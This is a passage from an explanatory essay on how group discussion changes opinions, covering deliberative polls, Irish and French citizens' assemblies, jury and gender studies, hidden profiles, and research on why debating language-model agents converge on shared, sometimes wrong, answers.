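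In every row of the table, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one moved much further than the other. On refugees, Republicans crossed the midpoint to oppose the cut, while Democrats, who already opposed it, opposed it more strongly. On the newborn bonds, Democrats moved to the Republican side. Fishkin and colleagues call this depolarization because they measure the distance between the parties, and they also count cases where both parties end up on the same side of the midpoint. Someone who tracked only the Democrats on refugees, or only the Republicans on the bonds, would have recorded polarization.

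Participants who began at 0 or 10 also moved toward the middle. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 ended at 6.49 on average, and Democrats who had given it a 0 ended at 0.73. As in the Finnish immigration experiment, some of this movement would have happened without discussion. But the two camps moved closer together on all 26 proposals even after Fishkin and colleagues accounted for the control group's changes.

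Feelings toward the other party also improved. On a 0-to-100 scale, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14, while ratings of their own party hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants meeting on equal terms and working together to prepare questions for the experts.

Since views moved so far, it matters who wrote and checked the briefing. On immigration, opinion became more sympathetic to immigrants on all the divisive proposals. The experiment cannot rule out that the materials or the experts leaned that way, because every participant received the same briefing. The organizers' precautions make this somewhat less likely, as does the drop in support for several progressive economic proposals. Participants also brought information of their own. All were registered voters, so none were undocumented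 immigrants, but many had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them.

### A year later

PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that a year after the event, participants had largely returned to their old policy views and feelings about the other party. They had lived through a bitter presidential campaign and a pandemic in the meantime. The organizers reply that a public consultation needs to record what people think when the arguments are fresh, and that later forgetting does not undo this. That is a reasonable defense of using the poll to advise a government, but not of expecting a weekend of discussion to make a country less divided.

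Some effects on political engagement did last. According to PolicyEd, participants who started with little interest in politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to vote, to know which party controlled each house of Congress, and to feel that their views were worth hearing.

Voting intentions also differed surprisingly. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The organizers think that participants had become more engaged and more inclined to vote in line with their policy views. They found no sign that dropouts from the later surveys had made the two groups less alike. Still, such a large difference a year after one weekend makes it important to know whether people willing to spend that weekend in Dallas were like the control group to begin with. The two groups gave similar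 answers about whether their opponents had good reasons for their views, and did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge.

Siu examines whether the effects last in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, using a July 2024 edition of the event. More than 400 young voters took part, and the researchers surveyed them twice more afterwards.

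### Changing places or moving in parallel

The mean and the standard deviation describe a group as a whole, so they cannot show which members moved. Suppose four people rate a proposal before and after a discussion, which could end in either of two ways:

| Participant | Before | After, first version | After, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 7 |
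| D | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Both versions end with the scores 3, 4, 6 and 7, so they have the same mean and standard deviation, and the standard deviation is half what it was before. In the first version, everyone has moved halfway toward the average and kept their place in the order. In the second, A has gone from the strongest opponent to a supporter, and D from the strongest supporter to a mild opponent. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing". They think the first pattern may come from conformity, and the second suggests people reconsidered the question.

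To measure mixing, they use a statistic called Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). It compares every possible pair of participants and checks whether the one who was more favorable before is still more favorable afterwards:

> τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that switch) ÷ all pairs

In the first version all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, three pairs keep their order and three switch, so τ is 0. A lower τ means more mixing. τ stays at 1 if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, or if all the views spread out or move closer together in proportion.

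Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two online polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta. The 2022 poll covered bullying and harassment in virtual worlds and included 32 countries. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and included four countries. An automated moderator managed the discussions and limited each turn to 45 seconds. People recruited in the same way were randomly assigned either to deliberate or only to answer the questionnaires, so Goyal and colleagues could compare deliberation with surveys alone, which was not possible in the 21-poll study.

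| | 2022 poll | 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberating participants | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| Control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Median τ after deliberation | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median τ in the control group | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions with more mixing after deliberation | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |

Deliberation increased mixing on nearly every question, but not by much. In the 2022 control group, which did not deliberate, about 35% of pairs switched order (τ = 0.296). After deliberation, about 38% switched. Most of the mixing therefore comes from the ordinary inconsistency of survey answers, and deliberation adds two or three pairs in every hundred.

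The control groups also suggest that repeated questioning may explain much of the slight homogenization in the 21 polls, which looks like mild conformity. When people merely answered the survey a second time, the variance of their opinions (the square of the standard deviation) typically fell by about 6% or 7%. For a group with a standard deviation of 0.25, that lowers the standard deviation by nearly 0.01, which is most of the 0.013 that Luskin and colleagues found.

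Deliberation affected the variance of opinions less predictably. In 2022, opinions spread out on 39% of the questions after deliberation, compared with 3% in the control group. In 2023, they spread out on only 9%, and variance fell by more than a tenth on nearly half the questions. Whether participants end up closer together seems to depend on the issue, which a general pressure to conform would not easily explain.

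However, more mixing doesn't prove that people reasoned independently. Goyal and colleagues calculated τ across all participants, who had talked in hundreds of separate rooms. If people in one room persuade each other to support a rule, and people in the next persuade each other to oppose it, everyone has conformed to their own room. But τ still falls, because many people have changed places in the sample as a whole.

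A third poll, Shaping Our Future, gives some idea of what happened during the discussions. Its 617 participants, from 38 US colleges and other post-secondary institutions, met in 116 groups. Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate 6,232 statements on their support for the proposal, from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favor), on how well they justified the speaker's point, and on whether they added anything new. For each additional point of average support in the discussion, the group's opinion moved 1.6 points further toward the proposal on the scale from 0 to 10. Among participants who said nothing about the proposal, opinion moved 1.2 points further.

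So people do follow the tone of the discussion in their room, even without a vote. Goyal and colleagues point out that the link was stronger where speakers justified their views better, which suggests that reasons matter as well as how many people hold a view. The novelty of the arguments made no detectable difference, although the persuasive-arguments account predicts that it would. The study had no control group, and participants may have spoken in favor of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them. The justification rating also gave credit for examples and anecdotes, so a vivid story could score as highly as a sound argument.

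## What happens to minority views when people must reach a joint decision?

Participants in a deliberative poll never have to agree, but a citizens' assembly must produce recommendations and a jury must produce a verdict. Some members usually disagree with the result, and how much of their disagreement survives depends heavily on how the group votes and what it publishes.

### Two citizens' assemblies

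Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on Article 40.3.3 of the constitution. The Eighth Amendment had introduced this article, which gave the unborn the same right to life as the mother and ruled out nearly all abortions. According to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026), the organizers chose 99 members at random from the electoral register, who broadly matched the census on age, gender, social class and region. Members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women with experience of the law, and discussed the evidence in small groups with facilitators. Under the Citizens' Assembly's *Terms of Reference*, a simple majority of those present and voting decided every matter.

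Members also helped write the questions. They suggested issues for the ballot, the chair and her advisers turned these into a draft, and members revised the draft before voting in secret. newDemocracy's *Citizens Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017) notes that the list of possible grounds for a lawful abortion grew from eight to 13 in the process. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published these results:

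| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep Article 40.3.3 in full? | No, by 79 to 12 |
| Replace or amend it, or simply delete it? | Replace or amend, by 50 to 39 |
| Replace it with a clause that lets parliament legislate on abortion? | Yes, by 51 to 38 |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reasons? | Yes, 64% |

The second part of the last question was about time limits. Of the 64% who said yes, 48% wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44% wanted 22 weeks and 8% wanted no limit. Those are about 31%, 28% and 5% of everyone who voted, so none of the three options had a majority. But 64% would allow abortion on request up to at least 12 weeks, and only 33% would allow it up to 22 weeks or beyond, so the 12-week limit was in the middle of the assembly's opinion. Readers can work this out only because the assembly published the detailed figures.

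In her closing speech, the chair, Mary Laffoy, assured dissenters that their votes and voices would have "a valuable place in the report" (Laffoy, 2017, *Closing Speech by Chairperson, Ms. Justice Mary Laffoy*). Vote counts alone fulfil only part of that assurance, because they show that 12 people wanted to keep the article but not why.

France's climate convention voted differently. The organizers selected its 150 members by generating random telephone numbers. The members spent nine months on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. Working groups drafted measures and grouped them into objectives, such as developing alternatives to the private car. Under the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Règlement des votes* (2020), the full convention then held a single vote on each objective, covering all its measures. An objective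 passed if it received more yes votes than no votes.

Members who disliked part of a bundle could propose an amendment if they had 20 named supporters. An amendment could remove a measure but not add one, and its sponsor and its opponents each had 90 seconds to speak. Any three members could also back a written minority opinion, based on arguments made during the deliberation, and have it included with the objective it concerned. This let dissenters record their reasons, which a vote count does not show.

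The final report of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020) records 98% support for the objective on labeling products with their carbon impact, and 95% for the report as a whole. According to *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*, the closest result was about 60%, for lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h. More than a third of the voters must therefore have approved a report that contained a speed limit they had not supported.

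Voting on measures as a bundle can produce a near-unanimous result despite considerable disagreement. Suppose an objective contains three measures, and a different 30% of the members object to each one. If everyone prefers the whole bundle to nothing, it passes with 100%, although 90% of the members dislike something in it. The French convention published the vote on each objective and an annex of rejected proposals, so readers can see which objectives divided the members, but the votes don't show which measures within an objective did. The Irish assembly voted on each ground for abortion separately, and support ranged from 99% for a real and substantial risk to the woman's life to 72% for socio-economic reasons.

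### Juries and the first majority

In American criminal trials, jurors must all agree. A juror in the minority can persuade the others, give way, or hold out until the judge declares a hung jury. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors to reconstruct the first ballots of 225 juries in Chicago and Brooklyn. The side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times out of ten.

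Majorities may prevail without wearing dissenters down. If most people who watched the same trial find the evidence convincing, they may well be right, and good arguments would then favor their side too. But a unanimous verdict doesn't show whether the last jurors to join it were persuaded or still disagreed when they changed their votes.

Dissenters seem to resist the majority better when they have an ally. Although one juror is enough to hang a jury, Kalven and Zeisel found that juries rarely hung unless four or five jurors had opposed the majority at the start. In *Political Deliberation*, a review of research on small-group discussion, Myers and Mendelberg (2013) describe a similar result from Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, where the pressure on a dissenter to conform fell sharply when even one other person agreed with them.

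In a study reported in *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of 12. To test the effect of the decision rule, they required some juries to reach a unanimous verdict and let others decide with ten or eight votes. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated longer and discussed the evidence more thoroughly, and their jurors changed their views more often. Juries that needed only a majority tended to stop soon after they had enough votes, whether or not they had answered the dissenters. Requiring unanimity thus gives dissenters more time to make their case, but it also gives the majority a reason to press them to give in.

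Social pressure may matter more for some questions than for others. Myers and Mendelberg describe a study of mock juries in civil cases. Arguments could explain the sums that juries awarded to compensate the victim, but social comparison better explained the sums awarded to punish the defendant, which depend more on values.

The make-up of a jury also changes the discussion. In another study that Myers and Mendelberg review, racially mixed juries deliberated longer than all-white ones, discussed more of the evidence and made fewer factual errors. The presence of Black jurors affected white jurors even before deliberation began, making those on mixed juries less inclined to convict than those on all-white juries.

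### How the decision rule affects who speaks

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether the voting rule affects how much women speak. They assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, each with zero to five women, and told each group to decide either by majority or unanimously. The groups had to choose the most just way to redistribute money that members would earn later in the session, so the decision affected their own pay. The groups talked for about 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and voted by secret ballot.

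This table gives the average woman's speaking time as a percentage of the average man's in the mixed groups:

| Women in the group | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 87% |
| 2 | 75% | 81% |
| 3 | 64% | 72% |
| 4 | 111% | 62% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke far less than the men around her. Under unanimity, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, probably because the group could not decide without her. Unanimity gives an outnumbered man the same leverage. In groups of four women and one man, the man took 29% of the speaking time under unanimity and 18% under majority rule, compared with an equal share of 20%.

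The groups with three women fit this account less well. Karpowitz and colleagues had expected women in the majority to speak about as much as men under majority rule, but these women still spoke much less. Women may need a larger majority to speak as much as men, or the result may be noise, since there were only seven such groups.

After the discussion, participants privately named the most influential member of their group. Where women were outnumbered, a woman came first or tied for first in 25% of the groups under unanimity and in 13% under majority rule. No lone woman did so under majority rule. Differences in speaking time accounted for about 59% of the combined effect of numbers and voting rule on the gap in influence. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, trace part of this gap to interruptions. Women who were outnumbered under majority rule received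 more negative than positive interruptions when they spoke, and then both they and others rated them as less influential.

The voting rule also affected what the groups discussed. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert counted references to children, families, the poor and the needy, which surveys find women raise more often than men. Under majority rule, women used about 6 such words per 1,000 when they were outnumbered and 15 when they were in the majority. Under unanimity, they used about 11 in both cases. Men's topics also changed under majority rule, with 19% of men mentioning children when the group had one woman and 62% when it had four.

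Finally, under majority rule, groups with mostly women set the guaranteed minimum income $3,580 higher than groups with mostly men. Under unanimity there was no significant difference. Raising a subject did not always help. When women were outnumbered under majority rule, groups in which they talked more about care and less about money set a lower minimum income. This last result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control what anyone said.

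The minorities in these experiments were people outnumbered by the other sex, who did not necessarily hold unpopular opinions. When Karpowitz and colleagues controlled for each person's views before the discussion, the gender gap in speaking remained. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic. A good moderator might have reduced the gaps. In deliberative polls, which have moderators and no joint decision, domination by men was close to zero on average.

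### Facts that only one person knows

A minority may also be a single person who knows something the others don't. Suppose three councillors must choose a site for a library, and each prefers the site they know more advantages of.

| Councillor | Station site | Park site | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | central, cheap, large | quiet, no steps | Station |
| Emil | central, cheap, large | near a school, room to expand | Station |
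| Farah | central, cheap, large | good parking, on a bus route | Station |
| All three together | 3 advantages | 6 advantages | Park |

All three councillors prefer the station, but if they shared everything they knew, they would choose the park. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In the earlier tram example, by contrast, sharing everything made the neighbors more extreme in the view they already held.

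Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups often fail to share what they know. They asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was the best given all the facts. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the favorable facts about that candidate among the members, only 18% did, although each group together still had every fact.

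One reason is that a fact known to only one person is less likely to come up than a fact known to several. Suppose each councillor mentions each fact they know with probability 0.2. All three know that the station site is cheap, so the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Only Dina knows that the park site is quiet, so the chance that it comes up is 0.2. Each councillor starts out unaware of four of the park's advantages and learns 0.8 of them on average. Each then has an average of 2.8 reasons for the park and 3 for the station, which still favours the station. People also tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already prefer, which makes the problem worse.

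Unlike the facts that a group loses through factual attrition, the decisive facts in a hidden profile may never come up at all.

This problem may affect political discussion less. Myers and Mendelberg cite a separate study by Myers that found no sign of it in political deliberation. Myers suggests that people with conflicting interests have more reason to search for information that helps their side. The students choosing a president had no such conflict. If Myers is right, open disagreement helps groups bring out facts that cooperative groups tend to miss, but only if the people who know those facts get to speak.

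### Sincere and assigned dissent

A group that lacks disagreement can appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the majority whatever they really think. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared this with real dissent. Some participants faced a person who sincerely disagreed with them, while others faced someone who had been assigned to argue that position.

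Sincere dissent led people to think of more solutions, and more original ones. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A group can answer a devil's advocate without taking them seriously, and may then feel that it has considered the other side.

The experiments compare two sources of opposition, and they do not show that a devil's advocate is worse than no opposition. An appointed critic can still point out a mistake or raise an unmentioned fact, which groups must do to solve a hidden profile. It is less clear whether an assigned critic can make people reconsider their own position. Many AI panels depend on assigned roles, such as the skeptic in Duke University's council.

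### Should a group aim for consensus?

Political theorists disagree about whether consensus is a good goal. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas describes an ideal discussion in which nobody threatens or manipulates anyone and only "the forceless force of the better argument" moves people. Joshua Cohen, who defends a similar ideal, says deliberation aims at a consensus based on reasons, but accepts that real discussions usually have to end in a vote. On this view, the minority can still regard a decision as legitimate if the majority gave reasons that the minority might be able to accept.

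John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer aim for meta-consensus, a shared understanding that people can reach while still disagreeing. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), they argue that people can reach it by accepting that the values on each side are legitimate, by accepting that the disputed factual beliefs are credible, or by agreeing on which options to choose from. For example, an opponent of abortion might accept that a woman's control over her own body is a serious value, and a supporter might accept the same about unborn life.

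Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young object that the norms of debate favor already advantaged people. Those with more education and status are more used to speaking calmly, generally and impersonally, and others are more willing to listen to them. Young therefore wants deliberation to include personal testimony and storytelling. Myers and Mendelberg describe Jane Mansbridge's study of Helpline, a workplace committed to equality, where a Black member recalled not knowing what people were talking about half the time. The white members had not noticed how much their discussions took for granted.

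Some critics on the right also suspect that deliberation favors one side. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, quote the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who saw the movement for deliberative democracy as "a power grab by the articulate class". They tested the suspicion on 65 survey questions on which opinion had changed significantly in deliberative polls. Participants tended to move toward more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist views. The clearest shifts were on factual statements, so people may have been learning rather than absorbing the organizers' values. The sample also left out every question on which opinion did not change significantly, so it cannot show how often deliberation has this effect.

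In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), Chantal Mouffe rejects the goal of rational consensus. She argues that every consensus rests on power and excludes somebody, and that calling it rational conceals this. She thinks democracy should keep conflict in the open, between adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their views.

### What the evidence settles

The evidence supports Sanders and Young's important point that an equal formal right to speak doesn't guarantee an equal say. The gaps in the gender experiments were large, but they shrank or disappeared when the balance of men and women or the voting rule changed. That is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that deliberation always favors the privileged. No single rule is fair to everyone, either, because unanimity helped whichever gender was outnumbered.

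The findings also suggest that unanimity does not prove the better argument won. Jurors may give way, members may accept a package of measures to get the ones they want, and three councillors may agree because none has heard what the others know. Habermas could accept all of this, since his ideal describes how people ought to reach agreement and does not claim that they always reach it that way. An observer therefore needs to know about the discussion as well as the result.

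Mouffe's claim that every consensus excludes somebody is too general for an experiment to refute. The narrower claim that joint decisions hide conflict is testable, and the assemblies show that whether they do depends on the procedure. The French votes on bundles concealed some disagreement, though the rules allowed members to record it in writing. The Irish assembly made its division visible by publishing a decision with the vote count, 51 to 38.

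The Irish ballot also comes close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus, because the members agreed on the list of options before they split over which to choose. But agreeing on the options is only one part of meta-consensus. To find out whether members also came to see the other side's values as legitimate, researchers would have to ask them, before and after the discussion, what they thought of that side's reasons.

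## How do debating language models come to agree?

When language models debate an arithmetic problem or an exam question, researchers already know the correct answer, so they can measure how often the agents agree on it and how often they agree on a wrong one. Outsiders can seldom check whether a jury's majority was right.

### The procedure, round by round

Du and colleagues introduced the standard form of multi-agent debate in 2023. Suppose the question is how many gems are in a chest that holds 40 diamonds, 10 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Three agents, all copies of the same model, debate it as follows:

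1. Each agent solves the problem alone. Two of them get 130. The third doubles the diamonds instead of the rubies and gets 150.
2. A program sends each agent the other two solutions and asks it to take them into account and answer again.
3. All three revise at the same time. The program then passes on the new solutions, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

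Copies of one model can disagree at the start because a model chooses each word partly at random. In the second round, the third agent might compare the solutions, find its mistake and correct it. It might also switch to 130 only because the other two wrote it. Either way, all three agents end up with the right answer here. But if two agents had made the mistake, copying the majority would have made all three wrong.

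Debate improved accuracy in early tests by Du and colleagues. On arithmetic, debating agents were right 82% of the time, compared with 69% for a majority vote among agents that never saw one another's answers and 67% for a single agent. On grade-school math problems, the figures were 85%, 81% and 77%. But the researchers also noticed that the agents were "agreeable" and readily accepted one another's answers.

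### Debate against a simple vote

Debate combines several attempts at a question with an exchange of messages, and the first of these may help without the second. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated them by comparing debates among five agents with a plain vote on the same agents' first answers. They used seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense among other subjects, and two small open models. These are the average scores when every agent read all the others:

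| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, voting scored higher than debate for both models, and longer debates scored lower than shorter ones. But the averages make debate look a little worse than it was. Qwen's entire gap after two rounds came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods scored about the same.

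A larger Qwen model had similar results on grade-school math, scoring 94.3% by voting and 94.0% by debate. Giving the agents roles made some difference. Agents told to speak as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer did better on medical questions when they debated (84.2%) than when they only voted (82.4%). But on math problems, a panel that included a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3% after debating, compared with 93.7% by voting.

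*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports only a slight average advantage for debate over voting, because the answers that debate corrects are largely offset by those it makes wrong. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) adds a control in which agents work alone, revising their own answers over the same number of rounds. Revising improved on a single attempt, but on a set of hard exam questions, the agents working alone did as well as the debaters or better with all three models tested. The benefit on those questions came from trying again, and other agents' arguments added nothing.

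### Why the average agent does not improve

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an agent's belief as a set of tallies, one for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching tally for each response it has just seen.

Let *p* be the agent's belief in the right answer, meaning that answer's share of its tallies. The theorem states that

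> expected *p* in the next round = *p* now

provided that the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

An urn with two right balls and one wrong ball works in the same way. Draw a ball at random, then put it back with another of its kind. With probability 2/3 the ball is right, and the share of right balls rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 it is wrong, and the share falls to 2/4. The expected share is therefore

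> (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3

which is where it started. A particular urn may fill up with right balls or with wrong ones, but across many urns the gains and losses balance. Right balls have no advantage except their number, and the starting share already reflects that.

If the average agent gets no better and no worse, it may seem odd that debate should lose to a vote. The urn can explain this too. Suppose three agents each answer by drawing a ball from the same urn and putting it back. We can calculate how often they would agree, and how often their majority would be right, before the urn has changed and after a very long series of draws:

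| Urn | Average agent right | All three agree | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 67% | 33% | 74% |
| After many draws, adding one ball each time | 67% | 50% | 70% |
| After many draws, adding twenty balls each time | 67% | 91% | 67% |

As the urn fills with one kind of ball, the three agents increasingly succeed or fail together. They no longer have the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, so the vote loses its advantage. In the last row, a panel of three is hardly more reliable than one agent.

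The model fits Choi and colleagues' finding that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round. It does not explain why real debates end so close to unanimity. The theorem holds for both the second and third urns, yet one produces agreement half the time and the other nine times in ten. Near-total agreement would follow if agents gave the answers they read far more weight than their own starting view, but the theorem doesn't imply that they do. The model also assumes that agents only count answers. An agent that could tell a good argument from a bad one would break the symmetry, and debate could then improve on a vote.

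### When debate beats a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the difference between debating and voting into three parts:

> Gain = wrong votes corrected with an answer that some agent already had
> + wrong votes corrected with a new answer
> − right votes spoiled

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a vote on the agents' first answers is right on 70. A minority of agents has the right answer on another 15, and no agent has it on the remaining 15. If debate corrects six of the questions where a minority was right and one where no agent was, but makes five of the 70 right answers wrong, it gains two questions overall. To do well, a debate needs a right answer among the first attempts and agents that recognize it when most of the others disagree.

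Whether agents can do this depends partly on the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the older Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing from interaction, as the theorem predicts. The newer Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% after debate, compared with 71.6% from a vote of 20 samples. Most of that gain came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where the score rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 3.2.

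Choosing varied starting answers can make a debate more likely to include the right one. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model produce ten answers and began the debate with the five that differed most. The share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. Final accuracy rose on most sets of questions, but on a broad set of exam questions both models still did worse than a plain vote. Choosing for variety can break up a correct majority, and the agents must then work out again which answer is right.

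Zhu and colleagues also had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10. Models are often confidently wrong, so the researchers trained them to give high scores only when they were likely to be right, and to use one another's scores when revising. In the urn, this is like adding more balls after a confident draw. If drawing a right ball adds two more right balls and drawing a wrong ball adds one more wrong ball, the expected share of right balls rises from 67% to 70% after a single draw. Zhu and colleagues proved that belief in the right answer rises on average whenever confidence goes with correctness in this way. Combining varied starts with trained confidence raised Qwen's score on grade-school math to 93.2%, compared with 90.8% for a vote and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On graduate-level science questions, Llama scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for a vote.

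Another approach trains the model to judge conflicting solutions. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model two of its own attempts at a math problem, usually with different answers, and rewarded it for ending on the right one. They show that debate then improves the average agent, as long as the agent's critique supports the right answer more strongly than its earlier belief did. With ordinary training, one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B lowered the average score on four math tests by 0.6 points compared with a vote. After the new training, debate raised the score by 4.9 points, from 56.7% to 61.6%. The gain was 0.2 points on the easiest test and 4.6 to 8.0 points on the three harder ones, where the first answers left more room for improvement.

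Even these trained agents usually did best in the early rounds and then got worse. Liu and colleagues explain that agents learn less from each further round, while their answers become more alike, which makes a vote among them less useful.

It may therefore be best to debate only some questions. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) let a leading agent answer alone and consult another agent only if the probabilities it gave to its own words suggest it is unsure. This matched the accuracy of full debates with only about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent produces. They also reconcile the no-change theorem with a rival theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which one strongly correct answer spreads through the group. In their account, debate is neutral when no agent has anything better to offer than the others, but it can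 correct errors when one does.

### From two against one to unanimity

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, looked at where agreement comes from. They ran debates among three copies of a model on up to 2,400 questions, using three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Their solo control, which they call reflection, ran for equally many rounds. These are the results after three rounds, for questions with a reference answer:

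| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (possibly chance) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Groups split 2–1 that became unanimous on the first majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

The last row covers only groups that started with two agents against one and ended in full agreement. The majority won in 73% to 83% of these groups. That is somewhat more often than if the agents had copied one another at random until all agreed, in which case the majority would have won two-thirds of the time. Being outnumbered may have swayed the lone agent, or the majority may have been right more often. The first majority on a human jury prevails about nine times in ten, but this is a weaker comparison because those juries are larger and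 often start out less evenly divided.

In a test of longer, twelve-round debates on 600 questions, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by the last round. When the models reflected without discussion, only about 36% of such groups became unanimous. This suggests that most of the agreement came from discussion and not just from extra thinking time.

Batra and colleagues express the cost as a number of independent voters. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the agents' successes and failures on the same question. Three agents are then worth

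> 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters, which is three if their errors are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. After twelve rounds of reflection they were worth between 1.70 and 2.10. A user who sees three agents agree after a long debate has little more evidence than one agent's answer would provide.

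The agents often settled on a new answer before they had written any reasons for it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents as soon as they had read the others' messages and made them answer immediately. When a Qwen agent changed its answer in a debate, this forced answer already matched its new written answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% under reflection. The gap was similar for Gemma (49% and 13%) and smaller for Llama (52% and 35%). The reasons an agent gives for changing its answer may therefore have come after the change.

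Arguments may still have had some influence. When the researchers showed Qwen either the other agents' bare answers or their reasoning with the final answer removed, the reasoning moved it about twice as far. But reasoning usually reveals the answer it leads to, so this comparison can't fully separate persuasion from copying. The agents also responded to who was speaking. A good track record influenced them more than the title of professor, and an agent gave the same text much more weight when the researchers labeled it as the agent's own earlier answer.

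### How one round removes disagreement

Copies of the same model might agree quickly because they are alike. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, used seven different models from seven companies, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The models judged whether pieces of code were correct, and Shu ran the code to check their verdicts. They first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, they read the others' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each model.

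| | Unanimous | Majority right | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | 91.8% | 8 cases |
| After one round | 95.2% | 92.4% | not given |
| After three rounds | 99.3% | 92.4% | 22 cases |

Nearly all the disagreement disappeared in the first round, but accuracy hardly changed. In that round, 96% of verdict changes were toward the majority the model had been shown. Before discussion, the majority was wrong in 24 cases, and at least one model dissented in 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong in 22 cases and no model dissented in any of them, so there was no longer any disagreement to indicate a possible error.

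These figures cover 291 of the 600 pieces of code. Shu dropped the others because at least one model failed to give a readable verdict in some round. This happened most often when the models disagreed, so the remaining cases were easier than average. Most of the failures came from one model, and the results were much the same without it.

Shu then varied what the models saw before giving their second verdict, using 280 cases that were available in every version of the test:

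| What each model saw | Unanimous afterwards |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78% |
| Nothing new, only a request to look again carefully | 84% |
| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 90% |
| The others' real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

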